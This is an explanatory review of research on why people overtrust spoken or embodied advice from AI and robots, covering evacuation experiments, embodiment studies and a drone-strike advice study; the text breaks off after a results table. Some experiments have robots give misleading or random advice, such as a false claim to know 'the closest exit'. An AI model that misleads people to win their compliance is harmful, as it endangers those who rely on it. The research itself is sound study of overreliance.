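# How voice and physical form lead people to overtrust spoken advice from AI and robots

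## What is overtrust, and how is it measured?

Voice assistants, car navigation systems, telephone helplines and some robots give advice aloud. Listeners judge that advice partly by its content and partly by features that may have no bearing on whether it is correct, such as the voice's speed and pitch, whether it hesitates, and whether it comes from a phone or a machine with a head and arms. Psychologists have studied how the rate and pitch of speech affect listeners since at least the 1970s, and later researchers extended the work to computers and robots. Safety concerns drew wider attention after Paul Robinette and colleagues reported in 2016 that people would follow an unreliable robot in a staged fire emergency.

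Spoken advice now has a large audience. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. Dictation only turns speech into text, so some of those people never hear a reply. According to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026), the company sees its latest voice models as a step towards a future in which people mainly use AI by talking to it.

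### Trust, reliance and compliance

Everyday language uses "trust" for both a feeling and an act, but research on automation separates the two, largely following a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See. Trust is a person's expectation that a system will help them when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Reliance is the observable act of following a system's advice, such as taking the dose a voice assistant recommends. Compliance means doing what a system asks or instructs, which need not involve advice at all. Someone who fetches a cup because a robot asked for one has complied, and the question of whether the robot was right hardly arises.

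How much people trust a system often doesn't match how much they rely on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A driver who is late for a flight may take the suggested route despite thinking poorly of the navigation system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add the case of a person who distrusts a system but has to use it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who take health questions to chatbots, cites experimental work in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on AI but not how much they trusted it. So listeners' ratings of a voice as trustworthy don't establish whether they would follow its recommendations.

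### Overtrust as misjudged risk

Robotics researchers most often use the definition from Wagner and Nayyar's *A Theoretical Conceptualization for Overtrust* (2018), in which trust is a judgement about risk. A person overtrusts a system when they underestimate the harm that acting on its advice could cause, the chance that the advice is wrong, or both.

An example shows why it helps to consider both the chance of a wrong answer and the loss it would cause. Suppose a driver asks a voice assistant whether a mountain pass is open. She believes that such answers are wrong one time in 50 and that a wrong one would delay her by half an hour. In fact, they are wrong one time in 10, and a wrong one means ten hours stuck in snow. Her expected loss, the chance multiplied by the delay, is 1 hour, but she thinks it is 0.01 hours. Of this hundredfold error, a factor of 5 comes from misjudging the assistant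 and a factor of 20 from underestimating the delay, which a reminder that the assistant makes mistakes would not correct.

*Overtrusting robots* (2021), a review that grew out of a robotics conference workshop, describes the field as lacking a shared framework. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2019), Wagner, Robinette and Howard report that their experiments partly supported and partly conflicted with their risk-based model of trust.

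Overtrust is also difficult to measure in practice because it consists of two estimates in a person's mind, and experimenters can rarely observe either. They usually measure overreliance instead, which is following advice that is wrong. For example, *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) measures overtrust by how far people follow a robot's bad recommendations in a virtual-reality emergency.

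Following bad advice is a reasonable but imperfect measure of overtrust. If an adviser is right 99 times in 100 and its mistakes are harmless, a person who follows the one wrong piece of advice has not trusted it too much. People may also follow a robot because they assume the experiment requires it, which is closer to compliance than to trust. Holbrook and colleagues try to prevent this by telling participants beforehand that they may leave the robot, roam anywhere and use any exit. They also run a baseline group whose robot shuts down when the emergency starts, because some people would have made the bad choice without any advice.

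The opposite of overtrust is undertrust, and the ideal between them is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability. A listener's trust can be calibrated on average even if she can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose an adviser is right 80 times in 100, and a listener who has learned this follows 80 percent of its advice, picked at random. She accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, so she accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. She would do better to follow all of the advice. Raees and Papangelis reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for the harder skill of telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference.

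### Four measures

Rating scales are the easiest way to measure trust. After interacting with a system, people rate, often from one to seven, how much they trust it or how intelligent it seems. These ratings are the most direct evidence of people's attitudes but poor evidence of how they act. Raees and Papangelis begin their review of 22 experiments with recent findings that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI at the right moments. Twenty of the experiments collected subjective ratings as well as data on behavior.

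To measure overreliance directly, experimenters plant errors in the advice and count how often people act on them. The result depends heavily on which cases are counted. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams who each played alongside two AI systems, counts only the occasions when the humans had the right answer first and then gave it up. By that stricter count, the AI misled teams 1.7 percent of the time, while teams missed 3.9 percent of their chances to be helped. But the misled rate rose above 10 percent when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, and teams missed 64.5 percent of the available corrections when one AI backed their own wrong answer.

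To count switches after disagreement, experimenters have each person answer alone, hear the advice, and then answer again. They then look at the cases where the first answer differed from the advice and count how often the person switched to the adviser's answer. This is better than counting how often final answers match the advice, since people would have reached many of those answers unaided. The procedure is somewhat artificial, because people in a smoky corridor don't write down a first guess before looking at the robot.

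For numerical judgements, researchers use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a person guesses that a jar holds 100 beans, hears the advice "160", and changes her guess to 140. The weight of advice is 40 divided by 60, or 0.67, meaning she moved two thirds of the way toward the advice. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. If the advice equals her first guess, the weight is undefined and experimenters must drop the case.

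The formula doesn't include the actual number of beans in the jar, so the weight is 0.67 whether or not the advice helped her. If the jar holds 150 beans, the advice cut her error from 50 to 10. If it holds 100, her first estimate was exactly right and the advice left her 40 too high. Weight of advice and switching both measure only persuasion unless the experimenter separates the trials with good advice from those with bad advice.

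### Persuading more and informing less

A hypothetical comparison shows how much that separation can matter. Two voices read the same 200 pieces of advice, half of them right and half wrong, to similar listeners.

| | Voice A | Voice B |
|---|---|---|
| People follow right advice | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| People follow wrong advice | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| People follow advice of either kind | 150 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
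| Gap between right and wrong | 30 points | 50 points |
| Good decisions (follow right, reject wrong) | 130 of 200 | 150 of 200 |

Voice A is more persuasive. In an experiment that used only correct advice, it would outscore voice B 90 to 80, and a designer might reasonably choose it. But its listeners are worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and in this example they make twenty fewer good decisions than voice B's listeners.

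But voice A leads to better decisions than voice B when the adviser is right more than 75 percent of the time. If the adviser is right 90 percent of the time, A's listeners make 85 good decisions out of 100 and B's make 79, because there is so little bad advice to resist.

That figure applies only if following bad advice does no more harm than ignoring good advice, and in safety-critical settings it usually does more. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this point about community health workers. A worker who rejects a correct answer relies on her training and her supervisors instead, while one who acts on an incorrect answer may give a patient the wrong dose. If the second mistake is three times as harmful as the first, voice A is better only when the adviser is right more than 90 percent of the time. If it is ten times as harmful, the threshold is about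 97 percent.

Each experiment below can therefore show overreliance only if it included wrong advice and recorded what people did, not just what they said about the system. A study that did not do both may still be good evidence about liking or persuasion.

Even a very large record of behaviour can be insufficient to measure overtrust. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 replies that people typed to checkable statements from chatbots. In 28.7 percent of them, the person asked for support or disputed the answer, and in the rest the person carried on without doing either. Much of this may be unexamined acceptance, but the transcripts do not establish which answers were wrong, and a person who carried on may have checked elsewhere or disbelieved the answer without saying so.

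### What a voice adds to the words

Prosody is the name for how someone says something, apart from the words. Its main components are these:

- **Rate** is the speed of speech, which researchers count in words or syllables per unit of time.
- **Pitch** is how high or low a voice sounds. Researchers measure it as fundamental frequency, the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close, in hertz. Men's voices typically sit somewhat above 100 hertz and women's around 200.
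- **Intonation** is the rise and fall of pitch across an utterance, such as the rise that turns "it's safe" into a question.
- **Loudness, rhythm and pauses** cover the force of the voice, the pattern of long and short or strong and weak syllables, and the silences.

Disfluencies are breaks in the flow: a silent pause in mid-phrase, a repeated word, or a filled pause such as "um" or "uh".

These components change meaning as well as impression. Block's *Dessa*, a web page that introduces a speech model from the American payments company, includes the example "I didn't say she stole my CUDA code" (CUDA is a programming platform for graphics chips). Stressing "she" implies that someone else stole it, while stressing "stole" suggests that she may only have borrowed it. Speakers produce that stress with pitch, length and loudness together. This makes human voices hard to use in experiments, because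 a person asked to talk faster will probably change several other things too. Synthetic (computer-generated) voices avoid this problem because many text-to-speech programs have separate settings for rate, pitch and volume, so a researcher can change one and keep the words and everything else the same.

Conversational systems have moved away from such explicit controls. OpenAI describes three stages in its own products. The original ChatGPT Voice used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a language model to write a reply, and a text-to-speech model to read it aloud. The user's tone could be lost in the transcript, and the replies were slow and stilted. The next version, Advanced Voice Mode, handled audio within a single model but still waited for silence before it answered. Uberti and Malkani explain in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* that such a system cuts users off if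 it guesses too early that they have finished, and feels sluggish if it guesses too late.

GPT‑Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is "full-duplex", meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. It decides many times a second whether to talk, pause or interrupt. It says "mhmm" while the user is speaking and slows down on request. For harder questions, it passes the work to a separate, stronger model while keeping the conversation going. The delivery and the substance of an answer can therefore come from different models, and an easy, attentive manner is no evidence that the answer is sound.

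Dessa, the model on Block's page, goes further in imitating human speech. Block released it as a research preview in October 2026, having trained it only on audio of human conversation, without text. In the company's recordings, it laughs mid-sentence, gasps at a surprise, supplies a film title the other speaker is trying to remember, and varies widely in speed and intonation. *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* (Croucher, 2026) notes that Block picked these demonstrations by hand, so they show the model at its best.

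Croucher argues that listeners used to know at once from a mechanical voice that no person was speaking, and that this protection is disappearing. In July 2026 OpenAI began adding an inaudible watermark to GPT‑Live's audio, which a verification tool can detect, but a person on the telephone doesn't have that tool to hand. Croucher's main concern is fraud and impersonation, where the listener does not know that a machine is talking. Overtrust can also arise without deception, because someone who asks an app about chest pain may trust the answer too much even though they know it comes from a machine.

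The best-known explanation for why a voice affects people comes from Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University, who proposed in the 1990s that people apply social habits to computers without thinking about it. In *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994), Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber found that people were polite to computers, rating a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. They also found that people treated two voices from one machine as two different speakers. The participants were experienced users who did not believe that computers have feelings. On this view, a few human cues are enough to trigger the habit, and a voice is a strong one. This differs from anthropomorphism in the strict sense, which is attributing human qualities to a machine, because people can act on the habit even if they would deny that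 the machine has those qualities. The habit may also wear off. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2023, people no longer showed the effect with desktop computers. None of these experiments tested whether people who are polite to a machine also obey it when it is wrong.

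## Do people follow an unreliable robot in an emergency?

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known test of this, a mock fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech). The team hoped to station robots in high-rise buildings to direct people to exits, and originally wanted to know whether people would trust them.

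### The mock fire at Georgia Tech

The volunteers, most of them college students, thought they had come to read an article and answer questions about it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers also told them the study was testing how well a robot could guide people to a room, but didn't mention a fire.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a press release, describes an experiment in which each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. A hidden researcher steered it. The robot led half of the 26 people in the main comparison straight to a conference room, but with the other half it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer sat reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway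 with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.

When each volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was in a different direction and marked with exit signs. All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost.

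With a group as small as 13, everyone would still follow the robot about one time in 18 even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost. Because all 13 followed it, the result also doesn't show whether the bad guidance reduced their trust. They may have trusted the robot much less after the detour but still enough to walk where it pointed.

In the main comparison, the robot had a poor record but pointed to a real exit, and an exit away from the main door can be the better choice in a fire. Wagner notes in his lecture slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, that evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through, and that many people die at the choke points this creates. Because the robot's advice was not wrong, following it was not overreliance, though it may have shown overtrust.

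### The other 16 participants

After everyone in the main comparison had followed the robot, the team tried three more conditions to see what would make people stop. The press release counts 42 volunteers, 16 more than the 26 in the main comparison. Wagner's slides list five people in an "immobilized robot" condition and six in an "incorrect guidance" condition, which leaves five for "broken robot". For several volunteers, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance condition, the robot pointed during the fire to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way.

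Wagner and colleagues report that, across groups, 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail "followed or stood by" it. Excluding the 13 in the main comparison leaves 14 of 16. The two exceptions may both have been among the six people the robot directed to the dark room, so at least four of those six must have followed it or stayed beside it. This fits the 2016 paper's summary that most of the six did not leave the way they had entered.

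The combined figure does not separate standing next to a robot in a smoky hallway from pushing past furniture into a dark room, which are different behaviors. The press release reports only that "some" people kept following the robot's instructions in that condition. It adds that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. The only part of the experiment that tested plainly wrong advice had six participants, and it is unclear how many of them followed it.

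### A robot that apparently did not speak

The most famous result on overtrust in robots is not evidence about voices, because the robot appears to have been silent. The press release describes lettering, lights and pointing arms, and neither it nor Wagner and colleagues' account mentions speech. In related design work, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016) focused on visual signals because people may not hear spoken instructions in a noisy emergency.

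The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of physical form, because no group received the same directions from something other than a robot, such as an illuminated arrow. The team had chosen the robot's design for clarity. According to Wagner's slides, tests with 368 people showed that a robot's movement alone did not convey directions, while several arms made them easy to understand. Some of the volunteers may have gone where the robot pointed because it was the clearest instruction in the hallway.

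### Why they may have followed

The researchers' first suggestion was that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. Wagner told the press office that people seem to think such machines know more than they really do and never make mistakes. The words "Emergency Guide Robot" on the robot may also have contributed, since someone who sees them in a large building can reasonably assume that a person responsible for fire safety put the robot there. But the robot carried this label throughout the experiment, so the results can't show how much it mattered.

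Another possibility is that people never considered the robot's record. Wagner and colleagues report that many participants looked almost entirely at the robot and did not notice the exit sign. Earlier research on fires found that people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions. The team defines trust as requiring that a person know she has an alternative, and it concedes that some participants may not have known they had one. When asked, 81 percent said that following the robot meant they trusted it. The researchers suspect that participants inferred this answer from what they had just done. If so, the answers are not evidence of trust beyond the fact that people followed the robot.

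Participants may also have guessed that the fire was staged. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Wagner's slides report low scores on a realism scale. A person who thinks the fire is fake risks nothing by following the robot, and if she has heard that its guidance is being tested, she may think she is supposed to follow it. The team replies that people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic. That is a fair answer for those who believed in the fire, but the low scores suggest that few did.

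A 2017 field study by Serena Booth and colleagues, which Wagner and colleagues describe, avoids this difficulty. The people in it did not know they were in an experiment, so they had no laboratory setting to reassure them. A robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Fifteen people thought the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. However, they were complying with a request rather than relying on advice.

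The last objection is that getting lost on the way to a meeting room is weak evidence that a robot doesn't know the fire exits, since a building's owner might well program the exits more carefully. Wagner and colleagues respond that most participants noticed the robot's mistake and followed it anyway. But a person can notice a mistake and consider it irrelevant. The volunteers' doubts about the dark room also give the objection some support, because there the error concerned the exit itself. Stronger evidence against the objection is that a similar detour in computer simulations did make people less willing to follow the robot.

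### Earlier simulations

Before the mock fire, the same laboratory had run a simulated evacuation for Robinette and Howard's *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*. In it, 15 male students each made seven trips through a virtual shopping mall that filled with smoke, six with a robot guide and one without. Five students followed the robot every time, and everyone followed it at least twice. Four said they stopped trusting the robot when it passed a clearly marked exit on the way to one further away.

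Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited 235 people online for two maze experiments. Participants chose before each of two mazes whether to take a robot guide. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds. A poor one either took 90 seconds or led the person to a corner with no exit and stopped. After poor guidance, self-reported trust fell by 53 percent. Reporting trust in the robot correlated fairly closely with choosing it, at 0.745, where 1 would be a perfect match.

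That match depended on the stakes. In one version, participants could earn up to a dollar extra by getting out quickly. After a failure, many said they no longer trusted the robot but chose it again because they thought a bad guide was better than none. In the other version, participants had to imagine an emergency in which they would survive only if they got out in time. Wagner and colleagues report that the share choosing the robot fell by 50 percent after one failure in this version, compared with 30 percent in the bonus version. In a pilot study, some people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes as it searched everywhere except where the exit was.

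A later simulation used almost the same scenario as the mock fire: an office, a roundabout route to a meeting room and a sudden emergency. Again, far fewer people followed the robot after it had got lost. The team expected the same result in a real building but did not find it.

Time pressure alone can't explain the difference, because the simulated emergencies also had a countdown clock. One plausible reason is that the simulated robot offered help that participants could accept or decline, which prompts people to consider whether the robot is any good. Nobody asked the volunteers in the hallway whether they wanted help. They opened a door, saw smoke, and saw the robot's arms pointing in a direction. The online participants were also safe at their own computers.

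### Leading, pointing and crowds

Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, tested whether people would follow a robot's directions when a crowd ran the other way. They placed 480 online participants in a simulated office, with about 60 in each of eight conditions. A robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, either directly or in a figure eight around some furniture. When the emergency began, participants had 40 seconds to get out. In some conditions, one robot led the participant to an exit on the right. In others, a robot stood still and pointed to the next robot along the route. Half the participants also saw a crowd of human figures running left. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away, and none of the robots spoke.

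| Robot's behaviour | Followed it, no crowd | Followed it, crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Leads, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Leads, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Points, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Points, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

The crowd had a very large effect, which is reasonable, since other people running in one direction may know something. The effect of the robot's mistakes was more surprising. When the participant was alone with a robot that led the way, an earlier mistake lowered the share of participants who followed it by 15 percentage points, which could be chance in groups of this size. With a crowd present, the same mistake lowered it by 33 points. People seem to let a robot's earlier mistakes affect whether they follow it mainly when they have someone else to follow.

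This may help explain the mock fire, in which each volunteer faced the robot alone and few noticed the exit sign. But it can't be the full explanation, because the Georgia Tech robot directed people by pointing, and only 19 percent of the simulated participants followed a pointing robot that had made a mistake, even with no crowd to draw them away.

### Giving people a reason

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues' *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020) used the same simulation to test whether a short message would persuade people to follow a robot that had already made a mistake. In every case, the robot led the way and was competing with the crowd. Each group of about 60 people saw one of four messages, and the researchers compared the share who followed the robot with the 12 percent who had followed one without a message in the earlier study.

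- "Excuse me, would you like to follow me?" raised following to 22 percent.
- Adding "because I am a robot" brought it to 25 percent. This is a "placebic" explanation, one that has the form of a reason but gives no useful information. The wording follows a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people complied more often with a request that came with an empty reason.
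- "Because I am an emergency robot" brought it to 32 percent.
- "Because I know the closest exit" brought it to 44 percent, almost level with the crowd.

Only the last two messages produced results reliably different from no message, so the experiment doesn't establish that an empty reason works. It does show that people will accept a relevant-sounding reason from a robot they have just seen fail. The robot's claim to know "the closest exit" was also misleading, because the two exits were equally far away. Participants couldn't check this in the time they had. Following the robot did them no harm in the simulation, but the same message would presumably have persuaded them just as well if the robot's exit had been blocked.

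Across the four messages, 47 percent of people said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance once the emergency began, but their recorded positions show that about 31 percent ended up in the corridor leading to its exit. Some may have started following the robot and then changed their minds, but a survey alone would have overstated the robot's influence by about half.

In a second experiment with 120 people, the researchers compared the short message about the closest exit with a much longer one, in which the robot described its camera and its knowledge of the building. The long message did not persuade more people, and it added about seven seconds to the evacuation. All of these messages were text on a screen. Speech would add tone and speed, and it might reach people who were not looking at the robot.

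### Smoke alarms in a real office

The Penn State group had planned to repeat the work with physical robots in the summer of 2020, but the pandemic delayed it. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes one condition of the eventual study. Fourteen people came to an office to do what they thought was a reading task, for $50. A four-wheeled robot with two arms, driven remotely by a researcher, led each of them to a cubicle. Four minutes after they sat down, an experimenter set off the smoke alarms. The robot turned, gestured towards the door and led the way to a more distant, unfamiliar exit. Twelve of the 14 people followed it.

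The wider results are similar. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports that 95 percent of 112 people, some alone and some in groups, followed one of two kinds of robot guidance. These appear to be the two kinds outlined in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), a robot that leads people all the way and a series of stationary robots that point. If so, pointing worked far better in a real office than in the on-screen simulation, where the pointing robots lost three quarters of their evacuees. They can't have lost that many in the office unless very few people met them, because only about one person in 20 refused to follow overall.

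Physical robots seem to attract more followers than simulated ones even when they have made no mistakes. This may help explain the mock fire result. The simulations had led the Georgia Tech team to expect people to be less willing to follow a robot that had made errors, but the simulations may have underestimated how readily people follow any robot in a real hallway. The 2023 evacuations can't show whether errors make people less willing to follow a physical robot, because the published procedure includes no robot failure and the exit was real. If most of these people would otherwise have gone back the way they came, the evacuations are evidence that a robot can usefully persuade people to take a different exit.

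However, not every study has found high rates of following. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) cites another team's staged evacuation in which only about 12 percent of people followed a physical robot.

### Virtual reality and real danger

Virtual reality is a compromise between a browser game and a smoke-filled hallway. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes plans to test whether a humanlike robot attracts more followers, to simulate shootings as well as fires, and to compare the results with physical evacuations. Colin Holbrook, Wagner and others developed the method in their 2023 paper.

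Both papers are mainly about how to run such experiments. The claims about what people did in the shooter scenarios come from a university interview, which reported that over half of the participants delayed their evacuation and that people followed humanoid robots more than other kinds. Holbrook's published experiments on simulated drone strikes concern a different sort of decision. The figure for delay is hard to interpret without results from a baseline group whose robot shuts down. Nayyar and colleagues cite a model of behaviour in disasters in which about 75 percent of people do nothing at first, with no robot present. If just as many people in the baseline group delayed, the robot would have caused none of the delay.

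Ethics boards would not allow researchers to put volunteers in real danger, so experiments simulate emergencies with virtual reality or artificial smoke. Wagner argues that results from calm volunteers may not carry over to people who are confused and frightened, and who may react to a robot without considering how well it has performed. If so, overtrust would be worse in a real fire than in a staged one. But volunteers' calm does not by itself show that they saw through the staging, since most people in real emergencies walk quietly to an exit.

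Real buildings also contain crowds, which drew people away from the robot in every simulated condition. Many occupants are also slow to leave. Wagner notes that some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation that followed the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. A robot that gets people moving could therefore save lives even if they trust it too readily.

Authoritative emergency advice can still be badly wrong. During the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, announcements over the public address system told evacuees to return to their desks. A robot could make a similar error. Wagner warns that it could lead people to an exit that no longer exists if nobody updates its map after building work.

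## Does a physical body make people comply more?

In the evacuation studies, more people followed physical robots than simulated ones, but those figures came from separate experiments that differed in much more than the robot. A better test puts a robot in the room with some participants and shows the same robot to others on a screen, with the same words and movements. Researchers call this varying the robot's "embodiment", a word that covers both whether an adviser has a body and whether that body is in the room. A robot on a live video link, for example, has a body but is not in the room with the participant.

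### An odd request

The best-known evidence that physical presence matters comes from Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues (2011). Participants moved books in simple tasks with a humanoid robot that was either beside them or on a live video feed. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but those in the same room were more likely to obey when it asked for something odd, such as throwing books in the trash.

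A robot's pointing is harder to follow on a flat screen, so some of the people watching the video may simply have been confused. To check this, the researchers gave some viewers extra three-dimensional information about the robot's gestures, and the physical robot still had the advantage.

People also kept further away from the physical robot, as they might from a stranger. This suggests that its presence made it more of a social partner, but not necessarily more credible. The team treated the odd request as a test of trust, and Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) note in *More Than Trust* that researchers often use compliance to measure trust. But a participant could think the request was silly and still comply because refusing felt awkward or because she assumed the experimenters didn't need the books.

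Other experiments tested situations closer to advice. In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007) had either an on-screen character or a humanoid robot interview people about their health. People had much more favourable attitudes toward a robot in the room, but their behaviour differed little. A year later, the same laboratory reported that people were more likely to choose a healthy snack after hearing health advice from a robot in the room than after hearing it from a video of the robot or an on-screen character.

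*The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* describes one of the few experiments that also tested a voice with no body. A hundred people solved puzzles with no advice, random advice from a robot, or advice tailored to their play. The tailored advice came from a voice alone, a video of the robot, or the robot itself. Those with the robot in the room improved their solving times the most. Because only the tailored advice came in all three forms, the experiment is evidence that a body can make good advice more useful, but it does not show whether a body makes bad advice more dangerous.

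### What the reviews found

*The benefit of being physically present*, a 2015 survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive and made a better impression when they were in the room than when they were shown on a screen. Real robots and animated characters had much the same effect when both appeared on a screen, which suggests that being present matters more than having a body. In Kidd and Breazeal's *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* (2004), however, people reacted similarly to a real robot whether it was in the room or somewhere else. The 2015 survey compared only the direction of results, so it counted large and trivial effects equally.

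Later reviewers averaged the effect sizes across studies and found much smaller effects. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, examined 34 studies that compared a robot in the room with a similar one on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no reliable difference in how humanlike the robot seemed, how engaged people were, or how strongly people felt they were dealing with a real social actor. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 1,944 participants, found that physical presence had no reliable effect on people's acceptance of robots, a category that included trust.

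These averages don't rule out an effect. For engagement, Esterwood and colleagues estimated a correlation of −0.19, with a margin of error from −0.41 to 0.04, which includes both no effect and a moderate one. The results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so presence may matter in some settings but not others.

A more serious limitation is that neither meta-analysis isolated compliance. An earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues found that physical robots did better on objective measures, such as observed behaviour, but not on people's own ratings. If so, a body could change what people do without changing what they say about the robot, and a review based mostly on questionnaires would miss the effect. Esterwood and colleagues tested for the same difference in their engagement data and did not find it, but they had only five studies of each kind.

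*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites similarly mixed findings. Some researchers found no difference in trust ratings between a robot and its virtual counterpart, or between a robot and a smart speaker. But in healthcare, people followed instructions from robots more than those from tablets. This is weaker evidence for the effect of a body than it seems, because robots and tablets usually also differ in how they move and behave.

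### Random advice about drone strikes

None of this work settles whether a body makes people follow wrong advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested that directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* by having a robot give random advice on questions that had right answers.

Participants played the operator of a military drone. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, and had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. The robot gave its own opinion, and participants answered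 again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot told participants that it could process this kind of image but could make mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs. It could not actually process the images. It disagreed with a participant's first answer in half of the rounds, regardless of whether that answer was correct. Participants did not learn during the game which answers were correct.

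In the first experiment, 66 people sat two metres from a life-sized humanoid with a moving face and hands. Another 69 saw a projection of the same humanoid, with the same height, speech and gestures. People reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but their accuracy after a disagreement was 53.8 percent.

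The body made no detectable difference to any of this. People did rate the physical robot as slightly more intelligent than the projection (4.09 against 3.86 out of 5) and slightly more alive. The questionnaire alone would have suggested a small advantage for the body that did not show up in people's decisions. With fewer than 70 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

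### How blindly did people follow?

Some simple arithmetic shows that people did not switch at random. Suppose they had reversed 58.3 percent of their answers regardless of whether those answers were right. They would have kept 41.7 percent of their correct answers and corrected 58.3 percent of their wrong ones:

$$0.721 \times 0.417 + 0.279 \times 0.583 \approx 0.46$$

That would have left them 46 percent accurate. They were actually 53.8 percent accurate, so they must have reversed wrong answers more often than right ones. If their first answers were as accurate in the rounds with disagreement as in the others, they reversed about 72 percent of their wrong answers and 53 percent of their right ones. Per 100 disagreements, that comes to 20 corrections and 38 new mistakes.

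People's confidence probably explains the difference. Those who switched had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. People seem to have known roughly when they were guessing and to have deferred more often in those cases.

Holbrook and colleagues regard the results as dramatic overtrust, and suggest that people might reasonably have become suspicious of an adviser that admitted it was fallible and then disagreed with them half the time. But a good adviser would also have disagreed often. If a participant who is right 72 percent of the time works with a robot that is equally accurate and makes its own independent mistakes, the two will disagree in about 40 percent of rounds, or roughly five out of 12, compared with six for this robot. Participants got no feedback on accuracy, so they could hardly have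 distinguished this robot from one as accurate as they were.

The experiment is strong evidence of overreliance, since people followed worthless advice and did worse as a result. The case for overtrust depends on what they assumed at the start. Their only evidence that the robot could process images was its own claim, and they gave up correct answers about half the time on that basis. It would be fairer to fault that assumption than their failure to notice that the robot was guessing.

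The decisions to fire followed the same pattern. When the robot disagreed with them, people acted against their own first identification 61.9 percent of the time. They were more reluctant to reverse when they had first identified allies than when they had first identified enemies, so they were somewhat harder to talk into a strike than out of one.

### A humanoid, a talking machine and a text box

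The humanoid in the first experiment was so expressive, both in person and in projection, that its manner might have hidden any effect of its physical presence. Holbrook and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment online, with 423 people and three virtual advisers. The first was the same animated humanoid. The second was a motionless machine with cameras. It spoke with the humanoid's voice and reacted to people's choices in the same words. The third was the same machine, but after a spoken introduction it gave its opinions in a text box and did not react to people's choices.

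| Adviser | During the task | Identifications reversed after disagreement | How humanlike people rated it (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Speaks, gestures and reacts | 67.9% | 2.61 |
| Machine | Speaks and reacts | 68.9% | 2.54 |
| Machine | Shows text, doesn't react | 65.1% | 2.30 |

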